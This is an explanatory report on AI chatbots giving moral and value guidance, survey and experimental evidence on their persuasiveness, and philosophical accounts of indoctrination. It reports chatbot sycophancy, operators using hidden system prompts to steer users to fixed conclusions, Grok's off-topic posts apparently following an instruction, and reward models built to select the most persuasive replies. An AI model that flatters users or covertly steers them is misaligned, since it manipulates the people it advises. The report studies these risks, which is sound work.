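# Persuasion and indoctrination in AI guidance about values

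## What is AI-mediated value guidance?

AI-mediated value guidance is advice or teaching from an AI system about what is right, good or worth caring about. It doesn't include advice about facts, such as how often people of eighty fall, or about means, such as how to hire a carer, though one conversation often includes all three. The systems that matter most now are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from text to produce text, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Because a chatbot can answer whatever its user says next, its guidance might be more persuasive than a lecture, book or broadcast. Users might also notice its influence less. A further question is when such influence becomes manipulation or indoctrination, which is roughly teaching that leaves people closed to reasons against their beliefs.

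Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father is 81, has started to fall, and dreads going into a nursing home. She asks whether she owes him care in her own house. The chatbot could say no, she owes him safety and company, and recommend a good nursing home nearby that would provide both. It could set out the considerations, such as what he did for her, what he wants, how much strain her job and marriage can take, and what her brother ought to contribute, and leave the decision to her. It could apply values she has already stated. If she has said that she puts promises above almost everything, and that she once promised him he would never go into a home, the chatbot can point out that by her own values she should keep him out of one. Or it could only ask questions, and let her work out what she thinks by answering them.

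Philosophers had outlined all four forms before chatbots were in common use. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) surveys designs for AI systems meant to improve a person's moral thinking. The designs include recommender systems that weigh moral factors, tools that collect arguments for and against each option, tools that check a tentative judgement against the user's deeper commitments, and a "Socratic Assistant" that tests the user's beliefs in dialogue.

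It is doubtful that, of the four, recommending influences the user most and questioning least. The daughter can see a recommendation's conclusion and reject it. A list of considerations influences her through what it includes, what it leaves out and what it puts last. Questions can also steer her. One design that O'Neill and colleagues describe would prompt users to consider whether they would feel shame or remorse if they went ahead. If an AI asked the daughter this about the nursing home but not about giving up her job, it would be steering her away from the nursing home.

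Before a chatbot can apply a user's own values, which looks like the safest approach, it must work out what they are. O'Neill and colleagues list several ways it might do this: surveys, direct questions, feedback from the user, inference from her behaviour, and inference from correlations across a whole population. With the last method, some of what the chatbot presents as her values would be a guess based on other people's.

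The kind of help she wants also matters. She may know what she ought to do but fail to do it, be unsure what her values imply in this case, or suspect that the values themselves are mistaken. A chatbot could most directly change what she cares about by helping with the last of these problems. O'Neill and colleagues mostly set that problem aside and focus on people who are unsure how to apply their values.

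In all four forms both parties speak, but the conversation can still be one-way, either because only one party can be influenced by it or because someone decided the conclusion beforehand. If a chatbot asks only questions and keeps asking until the daughter reaches the answer its operator prefers, the conversation is one-way in the second sense, even if she does most of the talking.

### How many people ask

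Nobody seems to have directly measured how common AI value guidance is. Pollsters and developers have measured similar things, but their figures vary considerably depending on the wording and whom they count.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. One in ten of all adults, or about a fifth of chatbot users, used them for emotional support or advice. Rainie and Anderson (2026) asked a broader question in *Human Purpose in Peril* and got a much higher number. In their May 2026 survey of 1,505 US adults, including 1,163 users of language models, 43% of users turned to the models for major decisions, and 34% said a model had played a part in a career change. Major decisions include financial ones, such as taking out a mortgage, as well as moral ones, such as how to meet a duty to a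 parent, so 43% is best read as an upper limit on the share of users who bring serious moral questions.

In the same survey, 73% of users said they follow a model's recommendations at least sometimes, 66% said they check answers against other sources, and 22% said they have felt manipulated. The last figure includes only influence that people noticed, or thought they noticed.

Spiritual guidance is closer to the subject, and rarer. NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) reports an August 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,011 US adults, in which 11% of AI users, or 6% of all adults, said they had sought spiritual guidance from AI. Nearly seven in ten AI users said they never would. But information and guidance are hard to separate here. NPR spoke to a construction worker in Florida who had asked an AI to explain a chapter of Isaiah because his religious leaders had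 never given him a straight answer. He came away with a lesson about choosing between good and evil.

AI developers can study users' conversations directly. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, began with a million conversations sampled from March and April 2026. Keeping one per user left about 639,000, and a classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%) made up about three-quarters of this group. The remaining quarter included ethics and spirituality, along with parenting, law and personal development.

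That 6% includes some questions outside the scope of this report, such as those about diets and job offers in which no value is in doubt. It also leaves out some that belong here, because it excludes requests for opinions in general terms. For example, it includes "Should I take my father in?" but not "Do children owe their parents care?"

ChatGPT has far more users and shows a similar pattern. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Self-expression was a small share, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. That is still a great deal of advice, because ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

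Most of these usage studies come from the companies that sell the chatbots, and outsiders can rarely check them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations, though even they saw only aggregated results. One group, at Stanford University, found that people handed over consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in more than half of conversations. None of these studies establishes influence because, as Anthropic concedes, a transcript cannot show whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

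### How a model comes to favour some values

The daughter's chatbot will lean one way or another on her question even if no one decided that it should. The lean can enter at four stages.

AI guidance about values starts with the training text. A language model begins as a program that predicts the next fragment of a piece of writing. Developers run it over an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. People who write about ageing parents express views on what children owe them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the views that appear most often, or that appear in the kinds of writing the developers used most.

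The next stage, post-training, is further training that shapes how the model behaves and what it favours. Developers typically have people, or another model, judge sample answers, and then adjust the parameters to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude was too ready to agree with users about their relationships. This is a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Anthropic's researchers wrote artificial scenarios that reproduced the ways users push back. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's "constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The next model, Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim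 that the new training data caused the drop. Still, people made decisions about values in this process when they wrote the constitution and judged that frankness should take priority over reassurance.

Models from the same company can differ measurably in the values they express. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, used Claude to label the values present in 309,815 conversations across three models and twenty languages. It reduced the labels to four scales, such as warmth versus rigour, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference to the user, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian.

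The differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values. Still, a daughter who writes in Hindi may on average get a more encouraging reply than one who writes in Russian, and neither could tell. Anthropic thinks some of the gap between models probably comes from character training, the part of post-training that deals with a model's manner and values. It suspects that uneven training data explains the gap between languages, but it has not traced the cause.

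Whoever deploys the chatbot can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. A church, a home-care agency and a nursing-home chain could all offer the daughter the same underlying model with different instructions about family duty. Anthropic lists how reliably such instructions shift the values a model expresses as a question still to be tested with its scales. O'Neill and colleagues treated outside influence on artificial ethics assistants as inescapable even before the current chatbots existed.

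The last influence is what the user has said, in this conversation or in earlier ones that the system has stored. Good advice needs some of this information, since the right answer may well depend on the father's health and the daughter's means. But users can also sway the answer by insisting. In Anthropic's guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 9% when users did not push back and 18% when they did. By topic, it reached 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic aimed its retraining at relationships, which had the most sycophantic conversations, although the rate was highest for spirituality, one of the topics closest to questions of value.

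A chatbot can change its answer during a conversation without being open to argument in any useful sense. Repetition and one-sided detail may change the answer as effectively as a good reason would.

### Persuasion and its measurement

Persuasion is changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication, whether by good reasons or by other means. Rational persuasion uses reasons that the hearer can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences someone through trickery, pressure, concealment or disregard for their reasons, though philosophers disagree about which of these is essential to it.

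Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, draw a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which appeals to a person's rational faculties, and manipulation, which typically bypasses them. A chatbot persuades the daughter rationally if it tells her truthfully what night-time care involves, but manipulates her if it plays on her guilt to keep her typing. They doubt that giving false reasons counts as rational persuasion, because the hearer then deliberates on what only look like reasons. They also note an objection to rational persuasion about choices that will change what a person values, such as becoming a parent. The objection is that even honest argument may intrude on her right to find out for herself who she will become. Taking in a dying father could be such a choice.

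Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether a chatbot persuades people, and most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Adult children should care for frail parents at home", from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. The chatbot argues for the statement with the treatment group and chats about something unrelated with the control group. Everyone then rates the statement again.

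Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation. The control group is needed because ratings drift when people give them twice, whatever happens in between. If the treatment group's average rises from 50 to 58 and the control group's from 50 to 53, the effect of the persuasive conversation is 8 minus 3, or 5 percentage points (pp). To test whether conversation adds anything to the argument itself, researchers need a third group that reads a fixed message making the same case.

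Whether a shift of 5 pp is large depends on how much people's ratings differed to begin with, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 30 points, a shift of 5 pp is 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17 SD. Cohen's d also expresses an effect as a multiple of the SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.17 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. On a question where people mostly agree and the SD is only 10, the same 5 pp would be half an SD. Percentage points from different studies are therefore comparable only when the scales and the spreads are similar.

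An average also doesn't show how the shift was distributed. A 5 pp average could mean that everyone shifted by five points, or that one person in ten shifted by fifty and the rest didn't move, and for a question like the daughter's those are very different outcomes. Some of the shift may be politeness, because people who have just heard a case argued can guess which answer the experimenter hopes to see, while a control group that chatted about something else gets no such hint. The average doesn't show how the chatbot changed people's answers, either. An accurate account of what home care demands and an invented statistic about deaths in nursing homes could each move people by 5 pp, and a researcher would have to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

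## When does teaching values become indoctrination?

An experiment that finds a shift of 5 percentage points in people's views shows persuasion, but it doesn't by itself show indoctrination, because the size of the shift doesn't reveal whether people are still open to argument. Since the 1960s, philosophers of education have debated what separates indoctrination from ordinary teaching. The word comes from the Latin for "teaching", and in the early twentieth century many Americans still used it as a neutral synonym for education.

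*Concepts of indoctrination* (1972), a collection of essays edited by the philosopher I. A. Snook, contains many of the early arguments. Titles such as "Indoctrination and doctrines", "Indoctrination and democratic method" and "Indoctrination and intentions" show where the contributors looked for what makes teaching indoctrination. Several later writers have looked instead at the state the teaching leaves the learner in. *DDI, ESK, and ME* (2009) compares a sentence from 1964 with one from 2004 and argues that a reader could think little had happened in the debate between them. The choice of account still matters a good deal for chatbots, because the same conversation can be indoctrination on one account and blameless on another.

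### Content and method

John Wilson, a British philosopher of education, defined indoctrination by its content. On his view, a teacher indoctrinates by teaching uncertain beliefs as if they were certain. According to *Another Look At Indoctrination* (Casement, 1983), Wilson counts a belief as uncertain if a sane and sensible person could know the relevant facts and arguments and still not hold it. This explains why few people mind when pupils chant their times tables but many would mind if they chanted party slogans, even though the teaching method is the same.

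If indoctrination means teaching as certain a belief that some sane and sensible people reject, we need to know who counts as sane and sensible, as the British moral philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out. If we are careful about whom we exclude, almost every moral belief has a sane opponent, and even a father who teaches his three-year-old that biting is certainly wrong is indoctrinating. Ranalli raises a similar problem about schools in the introductory essay *Indoctrination*. Lessons on why democracy is just promote an ideology, but few people would call them indoctrination. Counting only false or unjustified ideologies doesn't help, since reasonable people disagree about which those are.

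The account also misses some cases. John White, another British philosopher of education, imagined a teacher who wants to convince a pupil that Melbourne is the capital of Australia, and so also teaches him never to look at a map. This looks very much like indoctrination, although it involves no doctrine in the usual sense.

Nearly everything a chatbot could tell the daughter about what she owes her father is uncertain by Wilson's test. If it tells her flatly that she must take him in, it indoctrinates her unless it adds that thoughtful people disagree. This makes the content account easy to apply to a transcript, but it has the odd result that a single overconfident sentence would count as indoctrination even if she laughed at it.

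Other philosophers say teaching becomes indoctrination when its methods, such as censorship, propaganda, or appeals to authority, get learners to accept an answer without considering the alternatives. Ranalli's example is a compulsory class on the existence of God that penalizes students who question the teaching. Warnings about AI often focus on methods too. *Beware the AI indoctrination engines*, a commentary from the Swiss business school IMD, warns about borrowed authority and emotional appeals.

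Drill is the standard counterexample to the view that teaching becomes indoctrination when it bypasses reason, since drill does bypass reason and is a good way to learn French verbs. A more serious difficulty is that reasoning can be part of indoctrination. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whom Ranalli quotes, observe that the most flagrant indoctrinators use arguments all the time. A religious or political movement may teach its recruits the standard proofs of its doctrine and the standard replies to heretics. The recruits can then defend their beliefs rather well, but most people would still say that the movement had indoctrinated them.

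A chatbot doesn't seem to indoctrinate under a simple version of the method account, because it gives reasons when asked and doesn't punish questions. But it can resemble the movement's training in having a reply to everything. Suppose a home-care agency has instructed the daughter's chatbot to favour care at home. When she says that her marriage may not survive it, or mentions her job, the chatbot has a sensible answer each time. She has asked whatever she liked, but she comes away with arguments for only one side.

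### Whose intention?

Hare thought the difference between education and indoctrination lay in whether the teacher wants pupils to think critically about a belief or accept it blindly. Snook similarly defined indoctrination as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. This account works best for cases involving small children. A father who tells his three-year-old not to bite gives no argument and allows no dissent, but he presumably expects her to think about it for herself when she is older. So Hare, unlike Wilson, can say the father has done nothing wrong.

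Casement tested this account against five imagined classrooms. In two of them the teacher wants uncritical belief, and the verdict is easy. One teaches a theory of racial inferiority that he knows to be false, and the other teaches that premarital sex is sinful and hopes nobody will ask difficult questions. In the remaining three nobody means to indoctrinate:

- A teacher plays devil's advocate and argues that killers should be killed. Some pupils simply believe him.
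- A teacher discusses the morality of slavery in a lesson on the American Civil War. His pupils leave believing that white southerners are bigots, which he never meant to teach.
- A teacher sets out three views of stealing: that it is wrong, that it is sometimes right, and that "stealing" is just a word the weak use to protect themselves. He wants the class to decide and never says which view he holds, but his preference shows, and pupils who are in awe of him adopt it.

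Casement counts all three as indoctrination. White had already objected that if indoctrination requires no special intention, a teacher might be indoctrinating whenever he does anything at all. Casement answers that these pupils end up in the same condition as the victims of deliberate indoctrination, so it makes sense to call both indoctrination, one intentional and the other unintentional. White's objection seems fair for the Civil War class, whose pupils might drop their new belief as soon as somebody argued with them. It is less convincing for the lesson on stealing, where the pupils defer to the teacher and never weigh the views.

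That lesson also most closely resembles a chatbot that sets out the considerations and leaves the decision to the daughter. It is unclear whether a chatbot has intentions. If it has none, on Hare's account it can't indoctrinate anyone, no matter how its preferences show or how many users adopt them.

A defender of the intention account could say that the intention belongs to the people behind the chatbot. Two other philosophers in Snook's collection, I. M. M. Gregory and R. G. Woods, discussed a teacher who leads school prayers only to keep his job. They argued that the school gives his actions a purpose he may not have. A church does much the same when it uses a system prompt to instruct its chatbot to uphold the church's teaching on family duty.

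On the intention account, an influence can be indoctrination only if someone intended it. *Grok, Is This True?* (Kreuder, 2025) describes how Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, repeatedly posted about "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025 while replying to posts on unrelated subjects such as baseball. When users asked about this, Grok's replies referred to an instruction. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but if someone did write one, there is an intention to judge. By contrast, nobody appears to have intended Claude to be warmer in Hindi than in Russian, so on this account that difference could not be indoctrination, even if it changed the values of a great many people.

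### The closed mind

Callan and Arena, in a 2009 handbook chapter, define indoctrination as teaching that makes people closed-minded about a belief. In their sense, someone is closed-minded about a belief if she is so attached to its being true that she can't or won't give due weight to reasons against it. Typically the belief has become part of who she thinks she is, so considering the evidence against it feels like a threat. Michael Hand's *Moral education and indoctrination* (2018) takes a similar view, defining indoctrination as teaching that results in people holding beliefs non-rationally, whatever the teacher intends. Hand thinks it is bad because beliefs that don't rest on evidence respond poorly to counter-evidence.

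The outcome account handles cases that are difficult for rival accounts. It covers Casement's lesson on stealing, if the pupils really have become closed to the other views. It also covers the movement that trains its recruits in argument and the sincere zealot who welcomes discussion because she is certain that all the evidence supports her. Its drawback is that a failed attempt no longer counts as indoctrination. A teacher who preaches racial hatred to a class that ignores him has done something wrong, but he hasn't indoctrinated anyone.

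Ranalli (2022), in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*, offers better counterexamples: people who refuse to take climate change denial seriously, and children who learn that the Earth is round and never hear what flat-earthers say. They dismiss the alternatives without examining them, and little seems to be wrong with that. One could accept that some indoctrination is harmless. Ranalli instead defends a narrower account, on which indoctrination produces closed-minded belief by means of "epistemically insulating content", which warns that taking the alternatives seriously is wicked or foolish. An ordinary geography lesson contains no such warning, but a lesson in liberal democracy might. Ranalli accepts that teachers can indoctrinate pupils into liberal democratic beliefs as well as fascist ones.

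All this applies to chatbots whether or not they have minds. Two women might both decide, after talking to a chatbot, to take their fathers in. One could still listen to her brother explain why it is a mistake. The other would treat the same explanation from her own brother as proof that he never loved their father. The women might score the same on an attitude scale, but only the second is closed-minded. Using Ranalli's narrower account, researchers could also check her transcript for statements that gave her a reason to disapprove of her own doubts, such as that a loving daughter wouldn't even consider a nursing home.

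One chatbot is unlikely to do this alone. Taylor (2017), in *Indoctrination and social context*, criticises other outcome accounts for looking only at the indoctrinator and the victim. On her account, a whole system of people with authority produces or reinforces closed-mindedness. The daughter may hear the same view of filial duty from her minister, her aunts and a chatbot. The chatbot's influence could be small but still matter, particularly if she had gone to it for an outside opinion. Whether a chatbot has the relevant kind of authority is uncertain, although the many users who follow its recommendations evidently give it some.

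### Values that come before reasons

Small children complicate the debate about indoctrination because they can't weigh reasons for being fair until they can reason. They learn to reason from people who have already taught them to take turns, tell the truth and listen. The British philosopher R. S. Peters said that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, points out that this is a dilemma, rather than a logical paradox, for anyone who follows Aristotle in thinking that moral education starts with habit, because Aristotle never explained in detail how habit leads to autonomy.

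Hare's answer was that the parent intends the child to reconsider later. But a parent can sincerely intend this and still raise a child who never does. Hand tries to improve on Hare's answer in *A Theory of Moral Education*. He accepts that if reasonable people disagree about all of morality, teachers can't secure children's commitment to any of it without indoctrinating them. But he argues that reasonable people don't disagree about all of it.

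He starts from three facts about human beings: they are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, have limited sympathy for strangers, and don't have enough resources to satisfy everyone. As a result, groups of people tend to fall into conflict and stop cooperating. Sympathy and self-interest reduce the problem but don't solve it. People therefore have good reason to adopt some basic standards, to expect everyone else to adopt them, and to support penalties for breaking them. The standards forbid killing, harming, stealing, extorting, lying and cheating, and require people to be fair, keep promises and help those in need.

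Hand, in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, divides moral education into formation and inquiry. Formation cultivates the intentions, feelings and habits that go with a moral standard, and inquiry examines the reasons for having it. Hand thinks formation is defensible only if inquiry accompanies it. So parents may train a child not to steal before she can follow the argument against stealing, because that argument is sound and she will get to examine it later. Teachers may try to persuade pupils that the basic standards are justified, but on controversial ones, such as not eating meat or voting in elections, they should only explain the arguments on each side.

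White raises an objection that a clever pupil might make. Society won't collapse if he steals some sweets from the newsagent, so why shouldn't he? Hand replies that the argument is meant for calmer moments, when the pupil wonders whether to be the sort of person who steals, and not for the moment of temptation in the shop. Even in those calmer moments, secretly opting out is a poor policy. It works only if most people don't do it, and he would have to deceive everyone close to him for years. Most people also care at least a little about those they would harm.

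Hand considers the last of these reasons the most important, but it may also be the weakest point in his answer to Peters. Upbringing does much to shape how far our sympathy extends, so the argument may persuade people mainly because their upbringing has already prepared them to accept it.

Other critics doubt that Hand's approach avoids indoctrination. In *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, Clayton and Stevens challenge his claim that teachers can direct children towards his kind of morality without indoctrinating them. *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* argues that his justification fails by its own standards and could lead a teacher to indoctrinate by accident.

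Even if Hand is right, he has justified only a short list of standards, and most requests for guidance go beyond it. The list includes keeping promises and helping people in need, but not how much of her job and marriage a daughter should give up for her 81-year-old father. A chatbot that followed Hand's rules could tell her firmly that promises matter, but it would have to leave the rest open. The rules also forbid false balance. Hand thinks that treating a justified standard as controversial is close to deception, so a chatbot would mislead a student if it presented the cases for and against cheating in an exam as equally good.

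In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), an essay for the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel argues that trying to define indoctrination is a mistake because any definition will also condemn processes that nobody could do without. Children acquire a language, family customs and attachments long before they can assess them, and it is unclear what it would mean for seven-year-olds to be suitably open-minded about a flag on the classroom wall. Leaving the walls bare is also a value-laden choice. The problem continues after childhood, since a student who takes one course in political philosophy can't judge what its reading list left out. Pavel says her own first course shaped her life in ways beyond her rational control.

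The reading list is a good comparison for a chatbot's answer, since the daughter can't easily see which considerations the answer omitted. Pavel is surely right that no one can choose a list without making value judgements, but it doesn't follow that nothing distinguishes education from indoctrination. People can acquire a belief with little reasoning and still be willing to give it up, as many do with what their parents taught them. Under the outcome account, that willingness is the test. Pavel would reply that we apply the test unfairly, because we are quicker to suspect a stubborn believer in religion than a stubborn believer in individual liberty, but that is a good reason to apply it to both.

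### Three ways for an exchange to be one-way

Both parties speak in a chatbot conversation, unlike in a lecture, book or broadcast, but two old forms of question and answer suggest that this doesn't protect people from indoctrination.

A catechism teaches religious doctrine through set questions and answers. An assembly of English and Scottish clergy wrote the Westminster Shorter Catechism in the 1640s. Its first question is what the chief end of man is, and the learner answers that it is to glorify God and enjoy him for ever. Both parties speak, but the exchange can change only the learner's mind, and the clergy decided its conclusion in advance.

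Socrates allows more freedom in Plato's *Meno*. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks an enslaved boy, who has never studied geometry, how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy suggests four feet, but finds that this gives an area of sixteen square feet when he needed eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and after some more questions the boy sees that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Socrates insists that he has only asked questions. But he knew the answer throughout and drew the diagonal himself, and nothing the boy said could have changed his mind.

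So dialogue makes teaching two-way only in the first sense. The catechism and the geometry lesson are still one-way in the second and third senses, because only one party can be persuaded and someone has fixed the conclusion in advance. Yet Socrates hardly seems to be indoctrinating the boy, because the boy can check every step by counting squares and could have caught Socrates in a mistake.

Hand makes the same point with a maths teacher who guides her pupils to a solution without telling them what it is. He distinguishes didactic teaching, which works by telling, from directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils of a particular conclusion. The maths teacher is directive without being didactic. The philosopher Matt Ferkany, discussing Hand, describes this kind of moral teaching as "subtly or not-so-subtly guiding inquiry". Hand defends it only where the conclusion is justified. He thinks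 that on a question without a settled answer, a teacher can't reliably bring pupils to her view by reasons alone and will also have to use pressure or manipulation.

That condition matters because directive teaching by questions can involve some pretence. Hand agrees with the philosopher Laurance Splitter that a question needn't be open so long as it feels open to the pupils, which Splitter calls "the illusion of unsettlement". The illusion is harmless in geometry, where the answers are settled, but a chatbot that uses questions to steer the daughter to a nursing-home chain's answer creates it about a question nobody has settled.

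The second and third senses can also apply separately. A teacher who asks her class about eating meat may have no intention of reconsidering her own diet and still not mind what the pupils conclude. Only the pupils can be moved, but the conclusion is open. An operator could instruct a chatbot to concede every point the daughter makes about her father and still finish by recommending a home. The chatbot would then change what it says in response to her while keeping a fixed conclusion.

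It is hard to say whether a chatbot can be persuaded the way a person can. Even when it changes its answer because of a good reason rather than sycophancy, the conversation does not change its parameters. If the daughter shows it that it has misunderstood what children owe their parents, it will make the same mistake with the next user, unless the developer happens to use her conversation in later training.

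Some writers on teaching philosophy to children think the teacher should be as open to persuasion as the pupils. Hand rejects this for schools, because a teacher's first duty is to help pupils learn, and the teacher usually knows more than they do. His reason doesn't apply to the daughter, because she is an adult and it is far from obvious that a chatbot knows better than she does what she owes her father.

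The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire did demand openness from teachers, and many of the people he taught were adults. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* he attacked what he called "banking" education, in which the teacher deposits knowledge and the students receive, file and store it. In his alternative, "problem-posing" education, teachers and students investigate the world together, and the teachers rethink their own views in light of what the students say. A chatbot that invites discussion but can't learn from it meets only part of that demand, though people sometimes read Freire as objecting only to lectures. Freire's own teaching was arguably one-way in the third sense, since he expected his students to come to see that they were oppressed.

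### What an experiment would have to measure

On the content account, researchers could look for indoctrination by reading transcripts and counting how often a chatbot presents a contested moral claim as settled. They wouldn't need to measure users' attitudes. Hare's objection would apply again, because somebody has to decide which claims are contested and whose dissent counts as reasonable.

The method account requires closer reading. Researchers would look for false claims, emotional pressure and appeals to authority, and compare the considerations the chatbot raised with those it left out. They could also vary the method while keeping the conclusion the same. For example, the chatbot could argue for home care with two groups, giving one group both sides and the other only the case for home care.

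On the intention account, most of the evidence of indoctrination is outside the conversation, in system prompts, the instructions that guided post-training, and what developers and operators told each other. An experimenter can test whether a chatbot obeys a hidden instruction, which shows what an operator could do but doesn't reveal any operator's actual intentions.

On the outcome account, researchers should measure how open people remain to later counter-arguments. The size of the first shift in their views is little evidence of this. Suppose two groups rate their agreement with the statement "Adult children should care for frail parents at home", and both average 50. One group then discusses it with a chatbot while the other reads a fixed text making the same case, and both averages rise to 58. A week later, everyone reads a good argument for nursing homes. The text's readers fall back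 to 52, while the chatbot's users stay at 58. An experiment that ended after the second rating would have missed this difference.

That result alone wouldn't prove that the chatbot had closed anyone's mind. The text's effect may already have been fading, which researchers could check by having some people in each group read nothing before the last rating. The chatbot's users may also have heard better reasons. To test this, researchers could give some participants a strong counter-argument and others a weak one. Open-minded people should change their ratings more after the strong argument, while closed-minded people should hardly change theirs after either. Researchers could also offer everyone a choice of articles and record who declines to read the other side.

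Who makes the counter-argument also matters. The daughter might change her mind as soon as the same chatbot reversed its advice, but not if her brother gave her the same reasons. A test that used only the chatbot would then make her look more open-minded than she is.

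## Does conversation with an AI persuade more than a one-way message?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations to fixed messages as part of a larger study. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers asked 76,977 UK adults about political issues from a set of 707, including public-sector pay and housing costs. Participants rated a position from 0 to 100 twice. Between the two ratings, most of them discussed it with one of 19 language models that the researchers had instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

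Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking with the model. The messages shifted attitudes by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models added another 2.94 and 3.60 points. (They put the first gain at 41%, though 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.) A nine-minute conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive than a message.

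This is good evidence that talking with a chatbot persuades people more than reading a short text by the same chatbot, but weaker evidence that the back-and-forth is the reason. Two hundred words take about a minute to read, so the people who talked to the chatbot also spent longer on the issue and probably saw more arguments. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed a group that read a message as long as the chatbot's side of a conversation. The result also doesn't show that a chatbot would persuade people more than a sermon or a book, which are one-way but far longer than 200 words.

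Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a video message, a format political campaigns already use. In August 2025 they asked people whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that US state colleges charge residents. One group watched a human advocate argue for the policy in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Another group discussed the policy with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advocate's video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they aren't comparable with movements along a 0–100 scale.

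The experiment also covered a second policy issue, raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, but a technical fault left a blank page where the advocate's video should have been. Chen and colleagues instead used a figure from their own earlier experiment, reweighted to match the new participants. The result was 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. The difference is in the same direction as the immigration result, but the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

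Even on immigration, the chatbots and the video differed in medium, length and author. The chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while a minute of speech is around 150 words. A campaign manager could therefore use the experiment to choose between the two products, but it doesn't show whether dialogue itself is more persuasive. The typical participant wrote only 68 words, and the chatbot produced nine-tenths of the text.

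Conversation may not have the same advantage in decisions about health. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 879 people received no message, a single AI-written message, expert patient material, or a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot followed the style of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The single message raised people's intention to have a colonoscopy by 5.5 points and the chatbot by 4.2. The message raised their intention to take a stool test by 11.9 points and the chatbot by 12.9. Neither difference between message and chatbot was statistically significant.

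With only about 200 people in each group, the trial could have been too small to detect a modest advantage. The confidence interval for the stool test runs from 3.4 points in the message's favour to 5.5 in the chatbot's, which includes a gain as large as the one in the Levers study. For colonoscopy, the upper limit is 2.35 points in the chatbot's favour. The type of conversation may also matter, since motivational interviewing depends on questions, and a chatbot that mostly asks questions has fewer chances to give people facts.

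Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, also found that the models in the studies he reviewed didn't clearly outperform a static message. He still thinks that dialogue persuades better than broadcasting, and that AI matters because it can supply dialogue in bulk, whereas until now every persuasive conversation needed a person to conduct it. His point about scale seems right even if the gain per conversation is only about 3 percentage points, because a campaign that could afford a million leaflets could not have afforded a million nine-minute talks.

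### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The models in the Levers study differed in size, post-training and instructions, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.59 pp for every tenfold increase in the computing used for their initial training. Post-training could matter more than size. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, in August 2024 and March 2025, that appear to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. The later version was 3.50 pp more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing.

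Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift the reader. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 pp to the persuasiveness of two open-source models, which had started at 7.3 pp. The smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a small organisation with strong views could use the method as easily as a large company.

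Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, however, barely helped (0.26 pp). The reward model also helped less with models that their developers had already post-trained extensively, adding 0.63 pp on average. The largest gain from post-training in the whole study was 51%.

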